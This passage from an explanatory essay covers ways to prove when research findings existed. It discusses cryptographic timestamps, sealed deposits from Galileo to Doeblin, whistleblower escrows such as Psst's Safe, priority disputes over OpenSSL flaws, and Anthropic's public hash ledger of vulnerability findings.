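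It can, however, leave the evaluator without a proof. The evaluator depends on the calendar until Bitcoin confirms the hash and the evaluator downloads the rest of the proof. The program uses two calendars by default to reduce this risk, and its "upgrade" command fetches the missing part. The evaluator should run this command within a few days and keep the result.

The delay caused a problem in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026). Gracia wrote a plan for each step and stamped it with OpenTimestamps before running the step. For three steps, the Bitcoin block arrived 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only Gracia's own logs show that the plan came first. Even a block dated half an hour earlier would not have proved the order, because its time could be wrong by hours. A token from a timestamp authority would have dated the plan to the second.

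Readers also can't use Bitcoin to count an author's commitments, because one hash in a transaction can stand for any number of documents from any number of people. Gracia's *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* has a policy of declaring every withdrawn list of forecasts in a later stamped file, but outsiders can't search the blockchain for any he failed to declare.

### Publishing in the ordinary way

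The evaluator can also put its hash in a preprint or on a web page. A preprint server records when a paper was submitted or posted. Readers have to trust the server's operator not to alter that date, although anyone who downloaded the paper early can vouch for it. A page on the evaluator's own website proves little, because the evaluator can edit it. A copy in a web archive is better, because the archive records when it saved the page.

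An archive's staff, or someone who breaks into its computers, could still alter the copy. Todd later stamped all 750 million of the Internet Archive's files so that not even the Archive could change them unnoticed, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. A stamp doesn't rule out earlier tampering. But, as Todd argues, few people would break into an archive to alter a page long before they knew there would be a lawsuit about it.

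Haber and Stornetta made a similar argument for routinely stamping a company's documents. If the company hashes everything it writes each day into a log and stamps the log every evening, it commits to the contents of the documents before anyone knows which of them are incriminating. The log would also show if a document later went missing.

Suppose the evaluator finishes its report at 14:00 on 3 March and uses all of these methods at once. Each gives a different latest possible date:

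| Method | The report existed by | A sceptic has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | 14:01, give or take a second or so | the authority's clock, key and honesty |
| Linked timestamps | the time of the next genuine client's request | that some neighbouring clients are real and kept their certificates |
| Transparency log | 14:01 by the operator's clock, or whenever an outsider next saved the root | the operator, or the outsider |
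| OpenTimestamps | that evening, or some time on 4 March | that no group of miners has rewritten the blockchain |
| Newspaper | 4 March | the libraries that keep copies |
| Preprint server | the day the preprint appeared | the server's operator |
| Web archive | the moment the archive saved the page | the archive's operator |

### Proving "no earlier than"

With any of these methods, the evaluator could still have finished its report in January and waited to timestamp it. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that such a stamp is evidence only against backdating, which is a serious limitation if somebody accuses the evaluator of withholding its finding for two months.

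NIST's Randomness Beacon publishes a new signed random number every minute, which an evaluator can use to show that a file was finished after a given time. If the evaluator copies the number from 14:00 on 3 March into its report before hashing the report, the finished file cannot have existed before 14:00, unless someone at NIST leaked the number. With a timestamp token from 14:01, the evaluator can also show that the file was finished by then, which narrows the time to a single minute.

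Including a number published at a known minute does not prove that a finding was made at that minute, because the number could have been pasted into a report written earlier. *TimeMark* (2026) raises a similar problem with AI-generated text, where a timestamp shows when somebody registered the file but not when the model produced the words. The paper proposes a watermark that carries the time in the text. Whoever runs the model would have to add the watermark, and in a test of a company's own model, that may be the company.

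The evaluator can do better by making the test depend on the random number. With a pool of 10,000 tasks, it can use the number to choose which 100 to give the model. If it had run only 100 tasks in January, they would almost certainly be the wrong ones, so to cheat it would have had to run the whole pool in advance. This follows a suggestion by Haber and Stornetta, who wanted to date phone calls in both directions by requiring every call on a line to begin with a link from the previous one.

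### A study that combined them

In August 2026, a study of how language models turn written theories into programs used nearly all of this machinery. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, compared two ways of formatting the same theory and used 16 random bits to decide which material got which format. A sceptic might suspect a researcher of adjusting the design after seeing the draw, or of drawing again until the result looked convenient. To prevent both, Panossian hashed the whole study plan and software into a "seal", which named the exact future NIST number that would decide the draw. On 7 August, in Coordinated Universal Time:

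- at 17:33:22, a commercial timestamp authority signed the seal's hash;
- at 19:28:00, NIST published the number;
- at 19:32:26, the program made the draw;
- at 19:54:23, the last of 320 requests to the models finished.

The draw came from the first 16 bits of

```
SHA-256( label, hash of the seal, NIST's number )
```

so anybody can repeat it. The token shows that the design existed before the number did. Since the draw depends on the number, the requests that used it must have come after 19:28.

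Panossian also sent the hash of every sealed file to three OpenTimestamps calendars, because the two kinds of evidence "fail differently". The authority's token works immediately but depends on one company. The Bitcoin proof takes hours to complete, after which it depends on no company. When Panossian counted, 71 of the 76 Bitcoin proofs were complete, and the other five were from that day.

Bitcoin adds little evidence that the seal came before NIST's number, though, because the gap was only 1 hour 54 minutes and Todd estimates that a block's time can be off by more than that. The claim that the design came first therefore depends on the authority's token. Bitcoin is more useful for the written plan, which Panossian had stamped three days earlier, on 4 August.

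The published seal was the fourth attempt. The software failed near the end of the first, and the computer went to sleep during the second, 29 minutes before NIST published the number. The third completed all 320 model requests, but a check then found that the next step couldn't run. Panossian stamped a record of each failure before starting again, and published all three records. If Panossian had not disclosed the failures, the stamps on the fourth seal would have looked the same. Panossian also concedes that no stamp can rule out undisclosed requests to the models outside the study's software.

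### Keeping old evidence usable

The certificate for checking NIST's signature on that number was valid only until 4 September 2026, four weeks after the draw. A signature can still be genuine after its certificate expires, but a verifier then needs evidence that it was made while the certificate was valid. The evaluator may have to prove its date many years later, so it should store the certificates with its token.

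Tokens can also become invalid when the authority that issued them closes. Under the 2001 standard, an authority that shuts down should revoke its certificate and give a reason, such as having ceased operation. Tokens issued before the revocation then stay valid. If the authority gives no reason, verifiers must treat every token signed with the certificate's key as invalid.

A broken hash function or signature scheme would be worse. Haber and Stornetta compared timestamps with electronic payments, where a transfer made last year remains valid even if someone breaks the system today. People need to be able to trust a timestamp years after it was made. If forgery becomes possible in 2035, a genuine token from 2026 will look the same as one made in 2035 and backdated to 2026.

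The remedy is to stamp the old evidence again while it is still sound. Haber and Stornetta originally suggested stamping only the old certificate, but they and Bayer corrected this a year later. The old certificate contains only the document's old hash, so if someone later finds another document with the same hash, the renewed certificate will fit both. The new stamp must therefore cover the document and the certificate together.

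Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned this idea into a standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may need to keep signed data for 30 years or more. It provides for two kinds of renewal:

- **Timestamp renewal** is for when a certificate is about to expire or a signature method is weakening. The archive hashes the old token and gets a new token for that hash, without needing the original document.
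- **Hash-tree renewal** is for when the hash function that protects the document is weakening. The archive has to hash the document again with a stronger function, together with all the old tokens, and stamp the result.

For example, the evaluator might renew its token from 3 March 2026 in 2031 because the certificate is about to expire. In 2036, when SHA-256 begins to look weak, the evaluator hashes the report, the salt and both tokens with a newer function and gets a third token. A reader in 2040 starts from the third token, which shows that the older evidence existed in 2036, before anyone could forge it. That makes the 2031 token credible, which in turn supports the original.

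Only someone with the report and the salt can carry out the 2036 step. A journalist or regulator who has only the published hash can renew the token but can't move the commitment to a stronger hash function. So if a laboratory stops maintaining an embarrassing record, outsiders without the report and the salt can't fully maintain it.

OpenTimestamps proofs need renewal too. Bitcoin uses SHA-256 to link transactions to blocks and blocks to each other, so a serious break in SHA-256 would weaken the whole proof, from the report to the block header. A timestamping authority can stamp a hash made with a different function, which is another reason to use both an authority and OpenTimestamps.

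A timestamp has to be renewed before the cryptography behind it is broken, and Gondrom and colleagues leave it to the archive or the document's owner to watch for warning signs.

### AI and the life of a hash function

In the past, those signs often came years ahead, as researchers published gradually better attacks on a function. AI may shorten the warning. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The model also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster.

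Neither result endangers existing timestamps. HAWK is not in use, and the AES attack works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs an impractical amount of data. Anthropic reported small improvements, of less than tenfold, in attacks on the hash functions SHA-1, which is outdated, and Poseidon, which is more specialised. It reported no result on SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or on SHA-3. In September, Brömme noted that NIST still approved the SHA-2 family.

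Even a tenfold faster collision search would barely weaken SHA-256, lowering the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^125. An advance as large as the one against HAWK would still leave about 2^102 steps. The delay before the public learned of an attack is a greater concern. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July. The model found the AES result in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to confirm it. While a serious attack on a hash function remained private or unconfirmed, whoever had it could make forgeries that everyone else would accept.

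Some of the companies with the strongest models also publish commitments. One of them might be the first to learn how to find collisions, and readers wouldn't know which commitments it made after the discovery.

The evaluator can reduce this risk on 3 March by hashing its report with both SHA-256 and SHA3-256 and stamping the two hashes together. To swap the report, a forger would then need two documents that match under both functions, which have very different internal designs.

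## What does a sealed deposit add, and does it earn priority?

A published hash can only be checked against the report itself. If the evaluator goes out of business in 2028 and nobody keeps its files, the hash from 3 March will be useless. A sealed deposit guards against this because a custodian holds the whole report. The evaluator can also specify who may open it and on what conditions, but has to trust the custodian with the contents.

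### Anagrams

Seventeenth-century scientists had no hash functions, but some of them made commitments anyway. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope what looked like a companion on each side of Saturn. He wanted to go on observing without losing the discovery to somebody else, so he sent 37 scrambled letters to Prague, where Johannes Kepler was working:

```
smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras
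```

Later that year he rearranged them into *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple".

Kepler had meanwhile found a different solution, *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, which hails the twin children of Mars, and he concluded that Galileo had discovered two Martian moons. Kepler's Latin is odd, but it uses exactly the same 37 letters, so the anagram did not bind Galileo to one sentence. If another astronomer had announced moons of Mars that autumn, Galileo could have produced Kepler's sentence and claimed the discovery. Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877. The sentence Galileo had in mind was false, because what he took for Saturn's companions were its rings, blurred by a weak telescope.

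In a 1676 book, Robert Hooke printed the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs. He said he had known the law for about eighteen years, but the anagram is evidence for only the last two.

Galileo's letters could persuade only their recipients and people who trusted those recipients, while anyone with a copy of Hooke's book could check his anagram. In both cases, a successful opening showed that the author had the sentence at the earlier date, but it didn't show any of the observations or measurements behind it.

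### Envelopes at the Academy

A sealed envelope has room for the working behind a result. The French Academy of Sciences was accepting sealed packets before its regular series began in 1735. In March 1697, according to Pour la Science, the marquis de l'Hospital left the secretary a sealed solution to Johann Bernoulli's problem of finding the path along which a body falls fastest between two points. He opened it at the Academy four weeks later. In 1701 Bernoulli sent the Academy a packet with solutions to problems set by his brother and rival Jakob. He asked the Academy to keep it closed until Jakob's own solutions had appeared, so that Jakob could not accuse him of copying, but Johann's solution turned out to be wrong.

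The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) states that sealed letters are meant to fix a definite date for a discovery without publishing it. The author writes a name and address on the envelope, and a title if they like. The Academy records the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on a receipt for the author. The author can take the envelope back unopened at any time, or ask a commission to open it after two years. If the author dies, their heirs can have it opened but can't take it back. After 100 years the Academy may open any remaining envelopes and destroy what it sees fit.

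Some of these rules make selective opening harder. Each author may deposit only two envelopes a year, so nobody can seal 1,024 forecasts under one name. The 100-year rule eventually reveals failed predictions as well as successful ones, but too late to affect the author. The right to take an envelope back makes selective opening easier, because an author can quietly withdraw a bad prediction, although the register records the date of the withdrawal.

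An envelope also connects a document to a name, which a timestamp token doesn't. To anyone who trusts the Academy's staff and its register, it shows that the named person, or somebody using that name, had the document on a particular date.

### Wolfgang Doeblin

Wolfgang Doeblin grew up in Berlin, the son of the novelist Alfred Döblin, who was Jewish and on a Nazi blacklist. The family fled in 1933 and settled in Paris, where Wolfgang took up probability theory. *Wolfgang Doeblin*, a biography on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, credits him with 26 papers and short notes in a career of about five years. He received his doctorate in 1938, entered the French army that November and went to the front when war broke out.

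During the winter of 1939–40 he worked in his spare time on Kolmogorov's equation, which describes how the likely position of a randomly moving particle changes over time. In February 1940, expecting a German invasion in the spring, he sent his results to the Academy in a sealed envelope. On 21 June, with German troops minutes away from the village of Housseras, he took his own life at the age of 25 to avoid capture.

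The envelope lay in the archives for sixty years, mostly because nobody knew to look for it. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Kahane, who had a part in its opening, told the story in *L'affaire Doeblin* (2006). While preparing a conference for 1991, the historian of mathematics Bernard Bru found a letter from Doeblin that mentioned the envelope. The letter was in the papers of Maurice Fréchet, Doeblin's former supervisor. Under the 100-year rule, the Academy could not open the envelope before 2040 without the family's consent. Pierre Dugac asked Doeblin's brother for permission but did not get it. After Dugac died, Bru turned to Kahane, and the biologist who chaired the Academy's committee on sealed letters finally persuaded the brother.

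In May 2000 the committee found a school exercise book full of crossings-out. It contained a version of Itô's formula, which extends the chain rule of ordinary calculus from smooth paths to jagged random ones. Kiyosi Itô had developed his version in the 1940s. Bru had to reconstruct the text, and Marc Yor worked out how it related to Doeblin's earlier papers. The Academy published Doeblin's 44 pages that December, with 48 pages of introduction and notes by Bru. Bru and Yor (2002) later translated the main results into English in *Comments on the life and mathematical legacy of Wolfgang Doeblin*.

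The envelope proved that Doeblin had these results by February 1940. It could not show that they were correct; experts like Bru and Yor had to establish that. Itô could not have seen Doeblin's work, so the envelope did not reduce his credit. Some textbooks now call the result the Itô–Doeblin formula, but most people still use Itô's name alone.

If Doeblin had published a hash in 1940 and kept the exercise book with him, the book might well have disappeared at Housseras, and the hash would have been useless without it. He would also have had trouble publishing anything afterwards. *On the Exchanges Between W. Doeblin and B. Hostinský* (2024) notes that scientists silenced for racial or political reasons during the Occupation used sealed letters to record their work. But the Academy's copy would have stayed shut for another forty years if Bru hadn't read Fréchet's mail, so anyone who makes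 a deposit should tell somebody that it exists.

### Registration without examination

France's patent office, INPI, offers the Soleau envelope, which records the date of an invention's description without judging the content. Inventors can now file it online, and the office stores it for five years, or longer if the inventor pays for an extension. The envelope gives no right to stop other people from using the invention, but it can support a defence. Under French law, someone who already had an invention in France, in good faith, when another person applied for a patent on it may keep using it, although the other person still gets the patent.

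An Academy letter is weaker in patent disputes. According to Pour la Science, an 1844 French law ruled out priority claims based on a memoir left sealed with a learned society and opened only after the patent application. The law ended depositors' hopes of gaining a commercial advantage.

In the United States, an inventor can file a provisional patent application, which the patent office doesn't examine or publish. If the inventor files a full application within 12 months, the office treats whatever the provisional one properly described as filed on the earlier date. Otherwise, the provisional application lapses and the inventor loses the early date. The provisional description must let a skilled person make and use the invention, so a hash or a vague claim isn't enough.

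A preprint is a research paper that its author posts to an online server before other scientists have reviewed it. The server's staff usually screen it for obvious problems, but they don't check whether it is right.

| Record | Who can read it | Time limit | What the author gains | What the author doesn't gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy letter | nobody until it is opened | 100 years, then the Academy may open or destroy it | evidence of a date, under the author's name | any patent right |
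| Soleau envelope | nobody but the author, unless the author needs it as evidence | five years, renewable | evidence for a right to keep using an invention | a right to stop others |
| US provisional application | the patent office | 12 months | an early filing date for a later application | a patent |
| Preprint | everyone | none | a public date and, usually, scientific credit | exclusive use, or a finding of correctness |

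Posting a preprint can also prevent its author from getting a patent. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before applying generally can't get one, while US law allows a year after publication to apply.

The patent rules are of little use to the evaluator. It might be able to patent a new testing method, but nobody can patent the discovery that a model completed 37 hazardous tasks. A Soleau envelope would still be good evidence of the report's date. Publishing a preprint would earn the evaluator credit, but it would also make public what the model can do.

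### Deposits that open on a condition

Johann Bernoulli's packet was to stay closed until a particular event. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) studies such arrangements in general. In an information escrow, a person gives information to an intermediary, who passes it on only to certain recipients and under conditions fixed in advance. A clinic in Denver used one to treat addiction. A doctor with a cocaine habit, for example, could write a confession to the state medical board, and the clinic would send it if a random test showed he had used the drug again.

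Their own proposal was for victims of sexual harassment, who are often afraid to be the first to complain, but they suggest whistleblowers could use it too. Suppose two employees of an AI company each believe that managers are hiding a dangerous test result, and neither knows about the other. Each leaves a sealed report with an independent agent. The agent keeps the first report sealed until a second arrives about the same matter, then sends both to a regulator.

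Unlike a date alone, a match of this kind is evidence that the reports are true. The second employee couldn't have read the first report, so if both reports describe the same meeting and figure, they probably describe something that happened. The employees could still have agreed on a false story beforehand, and Ayres and Unkovic concede that collusion might be harder to detect in escrow than in open complaints.

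The agent could also let each person choose the smallest group in which their report can be released. Suppose five employees deposit reports in turn and choose 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The agent releases nothing after the third deposit, because only one person would accept a group of two or three. It releases nothing after the fourth either, because only two people would accept a group of three. After the fifth, four people would accept a group of four, so the agent releases their reports and keeps the one waiting for 99. Ayres and Unkovic decided against this design because they thought it would be hard to explain to users and would probably lead to fewer investigations than a fixed number.

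Ayres and Unkovic call reports that never find a match orphaned. Their simulations show that an escrow can do harm if it attracts people who would otherwise have spoken up. With a trigger of two, the escrow made an investigation of a harasser 37% more likely when 5% of victims would have complained directly and 5% of those used the escrow instead. It made an investigation 18% less likely when 25% would have complained directly and 45% of those switched. The worry is greater for AI hazards because only one researcher may know of a dangerous result, and that researcher's warning could stay sealed for good. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a sealed report into an open complaint at any time.

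Sealed reports can also be unfair to the accused. If an employee writes down a conversation with a manager in March 2026 and the report comes out in 2029, the manager has to answer a detailed record from a three-year-old memory. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who expect an accusation deposit their own accounts too. They also want the escrow to be legally separate from the employer, so that the employer can't demand the reports. A report deposited in March is therefore evidence of what the employee believed then, but the employer doesn't learn of the warning while it is in escrow.

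### How Psst's Safe works

The nonprofit Psst runs a service of this kind for workers in technology and the US government. TIME reported its launch in January 2025. Psst calls it the Safe, and Psst describes the process as follows:

1. The worker uses a personal device, away from any work network, and types in a concern. It need not be a complete story.
2. Software in the worker's browser encrypts the entry. The company's name and the area of work stay readable to Psst's legal team.
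3. The worker can ask to talk to a lawyer straight away, or only if somebody else files a related concern.
4. When two entries match, the lawyers decrypt those whose authors asked for advice on a match, and contact each author separately.
5. Each author decides what to do next, which may be nothing.

Ayres and Unkovic preferred to send matched reports to the authorities automatically. They feared that if depositors could decide after a match, some would file false reports just to find out who else had complained. Psst leaves the decision to the depositor but doesn't reveal who the other person is. An informant for the company who filed a false concern could still infer from a lawyer's call that a colleague had also filed a concern, unless the lawyers realized the informant's was false before calling.

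Only Psst's lawyers have the key that decrypts the entries, so depositors have to trust them. When Semafor published *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, Psst's employees were also matching the entries themselves while the organisation developed an algorithm to take over. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has built a prototype for the Safe that requires less trust. It encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and spreads them over independent servers, which release them to the recipient only when enough reports about the same company and topic have arrived. "AI safety" is one of the lab's example topics. Psst itself describes the Safe as the simpler system, in which its lawyers hold the key.

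The Safe is a poor place to store the evaluator's report. According to AIWI, an organisation for AI whistleblowers, it doesn't accept document dumps. Psst presents it as a way to get advice and find allies, and doesn't advertise a dated receipt. An employee who wants to prove the date of a warning should also timestamp a hash of it on a personal device, after checking with a lawyer that they may keep a copy.

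### Deposit or hash?

| | Published hash | Sealed deposit |
|---|---|---|
| The author loses the report | the hash proves nothing | the custodian still has a copy |
| Confidentiality | the author shares the content with nobody | the custodian can read it unless the author encrypts it |
| Court order | only the author has anything to hand over | a court can also order the custodian to produce it |
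| Dishonest or hacked custodian | an outside timestamp still fixes the date | the custodian can leak, lose, swap or misdate the document |
| Who can open it | anyone with the report and the salt | whoever the custodian's rules allow |

IESF, a French society of engineers and scientists that also takes sealed letters, accepts no responsibility if it loses or destroys them (IESF, 2021). A custodian who wanted to help a friend could also open an old envelope and replace the contents. The Academy's register, receipt and envelope would still carry the original date, because none of them records what was inside.

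An employer may sue to find out which employee wrote a deposited complaint. Psst promises to fight any attempt to make it hand over deposits, but it could lose, and a court could order its lawyers to use their key. Legal privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer in order to get advice, but in the United States it generally doesn't protect a document that already existed when the client handed it over. ASML's design would make a court order harder to carry out, because no single server has enough fragments to rebuild a report.

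For the public, however, the best reason to have a custodian may be that a court or regulator can make it hand over its copy, even if the laboratory has deleted its own report and salt.

The evaluator can have most of the advantages of both. It publishes a timestamped hash of the report and salt, then encrypts them and leaves the encrypted file with two or three custodians. It splits the key among, say, five people so that any three can rebuild it. If a custodian is hacked, only an unreadable file leaks. If a custodian swaps the file, the decrypted report won't match the hash. If the evaluator closes, three of the five people can still open the report. The evaluator can also make the encrypted file public, so that nobody needs to guard it. First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI on mathematics, posted its answers encrypted and released the key later. But public copies can't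 be recalled if the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher, so publishing the file is a bad choice for instructions that will still be dangerous in twenty years.

### Who gets the credit?

Scientists usually credit whoever makes a discovery public first. Isaac Newton had worked out the calculus by the late 1660s but hadn't published it. In 1676 he sent Gottfried Leibniz an anagram that encoded the problem he could solve but not his method. Leibniz published his own calculus in 1684, and a long and bitter quarrel followed. Historians now regard the two men as independent discoverers. Newton's private papers helped clear him of copying but didn't earn him sole credit for the invention.

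The French Academy's letters have a similar record. In December 1846 the Academy registered a sealed packet from an American, Charles Jackson, who claimed to have discovered that breathing ether prevents pain. William Morton had already used ether at a public operation in Boston that October. (Pour la Science misdates the operation to 1849.) The packet couldn't show that Jackson came first, but the Academy drew on it when it gave each man a prize. Louis Pasteur sealed his last letter in 1869 to head off any dispute over priority, six days after reading an Austrian paper on a silkworm disease he was studying. No dispute arose, so he never had it opened.

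Patent law is stricter. Since 2013 the United States has favoured the first inventor to file an application. Before that it favoured the first to invent, but even then an inventor who concealed an invention could lose to someone who made it later and didn't hide it. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a time in exchange for telling the public how the invention works, which someone who seals an invention hasn't done.

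### Two reports of one flaw

Software security has a different rule, under which the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who credit the finder when they publish the fix. On 7 April 2026 OpenSSL (2026), the project behind a widely used encryption library, announced seven such fixes. One fixed a bug that could make a program read up to 15 bytes past the end of its data and crash. Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of the security firm AISLE had reported it on 6 January. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March, 63 days later.

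OpenSSL's announcement gives both dates and credits AISLE with the fix. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-28386* (2026) is the bug's entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. It names all three people as reporters and Fort again as a developer of the fix, but its credits give no dates, so they don't show who reported the bug first. The catalogue number was reserved on 27 February, eleven days before Anthropic's report.

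Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, argues that AISLE's specialised system beat a company with a stronger model, while granting that one case can't support sweeping conclusions. The dates show who reported the bug first, but they don't quite settle even this case, because Anthropic might have found the bug weeks before 10 March and spent the time checking it. If Anthropic had timestamped a hash on the day it wrote down its finding, we could now see how long it took to report. A hash from December would have shown that Anthropic knew first, but also that it left the bug unreported for three months. AISLE would still deserve the credit for getting the bug fixed.

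A count of discoveries also depends on whether it includes flaws that someone else reported first. Fort says AISLE discovered five of the seven flaws. By OpenSSL's dates, AISLE was the first to report three of them. It was the third of four to report another, and the last of six to report CVE-2026-28389, 45 days after the first report. Its researchers may well have found those two independently, but so did several other people.

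Such collisions seem to be becoming common. OpenSSL also received two reports of one of the flaws it announced in January. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the second came from an outside researcher, 33 days after AISLE's. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found several flaws on Anthropic's public list that seemed to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he suggests that the maintainers or another researcher may have found them first.

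### Should a sealed finding count?

Some findings can't follow either rule, because publishing them is dangerous and no maintainer can fix them. Suppose two evaluators discover that a model whose weights anyone can download gives useful help with making a pathogen. One seals its report and warns the authorities, while the other posts a paper with the transcripts. If credit goes to whoever publishes first, the evaluator that did the more harmful thing gets it, and the careful one has nothing to show funders or future employers. Researchers who want careers will then publish too much or choose safer subjects. Giving credit for sealed reports would also help researchers whose contracts forbid them to publish, whose position is something like that of the scientists silenced under the Occupation.

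The objection to giving sealed deposits priority is that it rewards people for withholding results. Nobody could build on Doeblin's results for sixty years, and Itô had to find the formula again. Doeblin had no choice about that, but a company can choose to publish its findings instead of sealing them. If an old envelope could take priority away from a published paper, anyone who published would risk losing credit to someone who had done less work. The rule would also encourage people to seal guesses. When the insect phylloxera was destroying France's vineyards in the nineteenth century, the Academy received many sealed remedies, and according to Pour la Science at most one of them worked. A company could now have a model write thousands of plausible findings, seal them all, and claim the ones that other people later confirmed.

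The objection seems right about priority but wrong about credit in general. A sealed record can fairly earn its author recognition as an independent discoverer once someone has examined the finding and the author has accounted for the other envelopes. It is better to date priority from the day the author told somebody who could act on the finding. OpenSSL does roughly this, and the careful evaluator loses nothing under this rule because it warned the authorities at once. The rule requires a recipient who will keep a dated record and confirm it later, which a regulator could do for hazards that no maintainer can fix.

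It also removes most of the reward for waiting. Six groups reported CVE-2026-28389 between 13 February and 30 March. Someone who had sealed a description of the flaw on 1 February and told no one could have proved in April that they knew of it before all six groups, but they would also have shown that they hadn't reported it.

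## What happened when Anthropic published thousands of commitments?

Anthropic started with 15 hashes in a blog post on 7 April 2026. By 2 November its public ledger held 7,349. Anthropic has opened enough of them for outsiders to check how the system works, and the dates are its weakest part.

### The first 15 hashes

The post accompanied the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

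Carlini and colleagues listed 15 SHA3-224 hashes in place of details about unpatched flaws. Seven were hashes of written reports, and eight were of proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate a flaw by exploiting it. Six of the 15 concerned ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer, and three concerned cryptography libraries. The rest included attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. A footnote allowed for the possibility of empty files, but even if none is empty, 15 documents can't confirm that the model had found thousands of serious flaws.

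For any flaw Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the promised 135 days ended by 20 August. Anthropic didn't give the reporting dates, so outsiders can't work out the deadline for each hash. The post still displayed all 15 hashes on 17 July, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any of them.

Readers can make a good guess at what two of the hashes stand for. Carlini and colleagues wrote that one of the cryptography reports described a critical flaw in certificate checking that had become public that morning. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes such a flaw in a library called Botan and has the same date. The post also described a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that isolates customers' virtual computers on a shared machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) shows that Amazon submitted a very similar flaw in its monitor,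 Firecracker, to the US government's catalogue that evening. GCVE (2026), another catalogue, credits Anthropic with finding it.

Neither match opens a hash. Anthropic later published a full report on the Botan flaw, but that report is a new document with a new hash. To open the April hash, Anthropic would have to release the exact file from April. If the match is right, the flaw has been public since the day of the post, so Anthropic has little reason to keep that file private unless it mentions other flaws that are still secret.

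### From a blog post to a ledger

On 22 May Anthropic launched a web page with statistics on the flaws its models had found and a ledger of hashes. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described the page on a public mailing list the next day, when the ledger had 1,611 entries. It grew faster than the number of known fixes:

| | 22–23 May | Around the start of September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
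| Possible flaws the models had found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Flaws Anthropic knew to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The ledger covers only findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report, about a fifth of the November total. It leaves out most of the model's raw output, including any false alarms Anthropic discarded early, so readers can't use it to estimate how often the model is wrong.

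Each entry is a SHA3-512 hash, 128 characters long, of a small data file that Anthropic calls the preimage. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the file contains:

- the finding's identifier, title, project and type of flaw;
- the times when Anthropic created the record and discovered the flaw;
- the version of the software and the location of the flaw in its code;
- the severity, as rated by the model and by an outside security firm;
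- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw;
- a SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept.

Anthropic writes "null" for anything it doesn't know or doesn't want to commit to. It hashes the file in a canonical format, with sorted field names and no spaces between items.

Including a hash of the proof of concept lets Anthropic publish a report and commit to the attack program without revealing it. But the field for this hash is null in the five opened preimages discussed below, so those entries commit Anthropic to its description of the flaw but not to the program that demonstrates it.

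The public learns about each finding in stages:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | the hash and a commitment date |
| After it tells them | also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to a page about the finding |

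Anthropic marks an entry "disclosed" at the second stage, when only the maintainers know the details. The page about a finding, which Anthropic calls a card, normally includes the preimage. A reader can check it as follows:

1. Download the preimage file from the card.
2. Compute its SHA3-512 hash, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-512 preimage.json`.
3. Compare the result with the hash in the ledger, preferably in a copy that somebody saved before Anthropic revealed the finding.

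Copying the text from the card into a new file won't work, because the card spreads it over many lines and the extra spaces change the hash.

### Withdrawn entries

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from the ledger. This does much to remedy selective opening, because readers can count the commitments and see the status of each.

The weak point is that outsiders can't tell why Anthropic withdrew an entry. If Anthropic withdraws one before revealing it, the public sees only a crossed-out hash and a date, and Anthropic doesn't reveal the contents later. The reason may be innocent. Anthropic may have found that the flaw was already known or that the model was wrong, or it may have edited the report, which produces a new hash and therefore a new entry. By September, there were 245 withdrawn entries. A category such as "edited" or "false alarm" beside each one would explain the withdrawal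 without giving an attacker anything useful.

Anthropic has a separate label, "duplicate", for a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. It sometimes relabels an entry after revealing it, in which case the identifier stays visible. If it retracts a published report, it keeps the hash but withholds the report and the preimage.

The ledger is an ordinary web page under Anthropic's control, so readers who want to check that nothing has disappeared must compare copies saved at different times. One such comparison shows two identifiers for the same serious flaw in the publishing software Ghost. Garrity gave it as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR in June, and Anthropic listed it as ANT-2026-69D8H6RP in November. The identifier is part of the preimage, so the two entries must have different hashes. Anthropic may have recorded the flaw twice and marked one entry as a duplicate.

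### Hiding without a salt

None of the listed fields is a salt, so Anthropic relies on the whole file being hard to guess. To test a suspicion about an unpatched flaw, an attacker would need to reproduce the title and description word for word and the record's creation time to the second.

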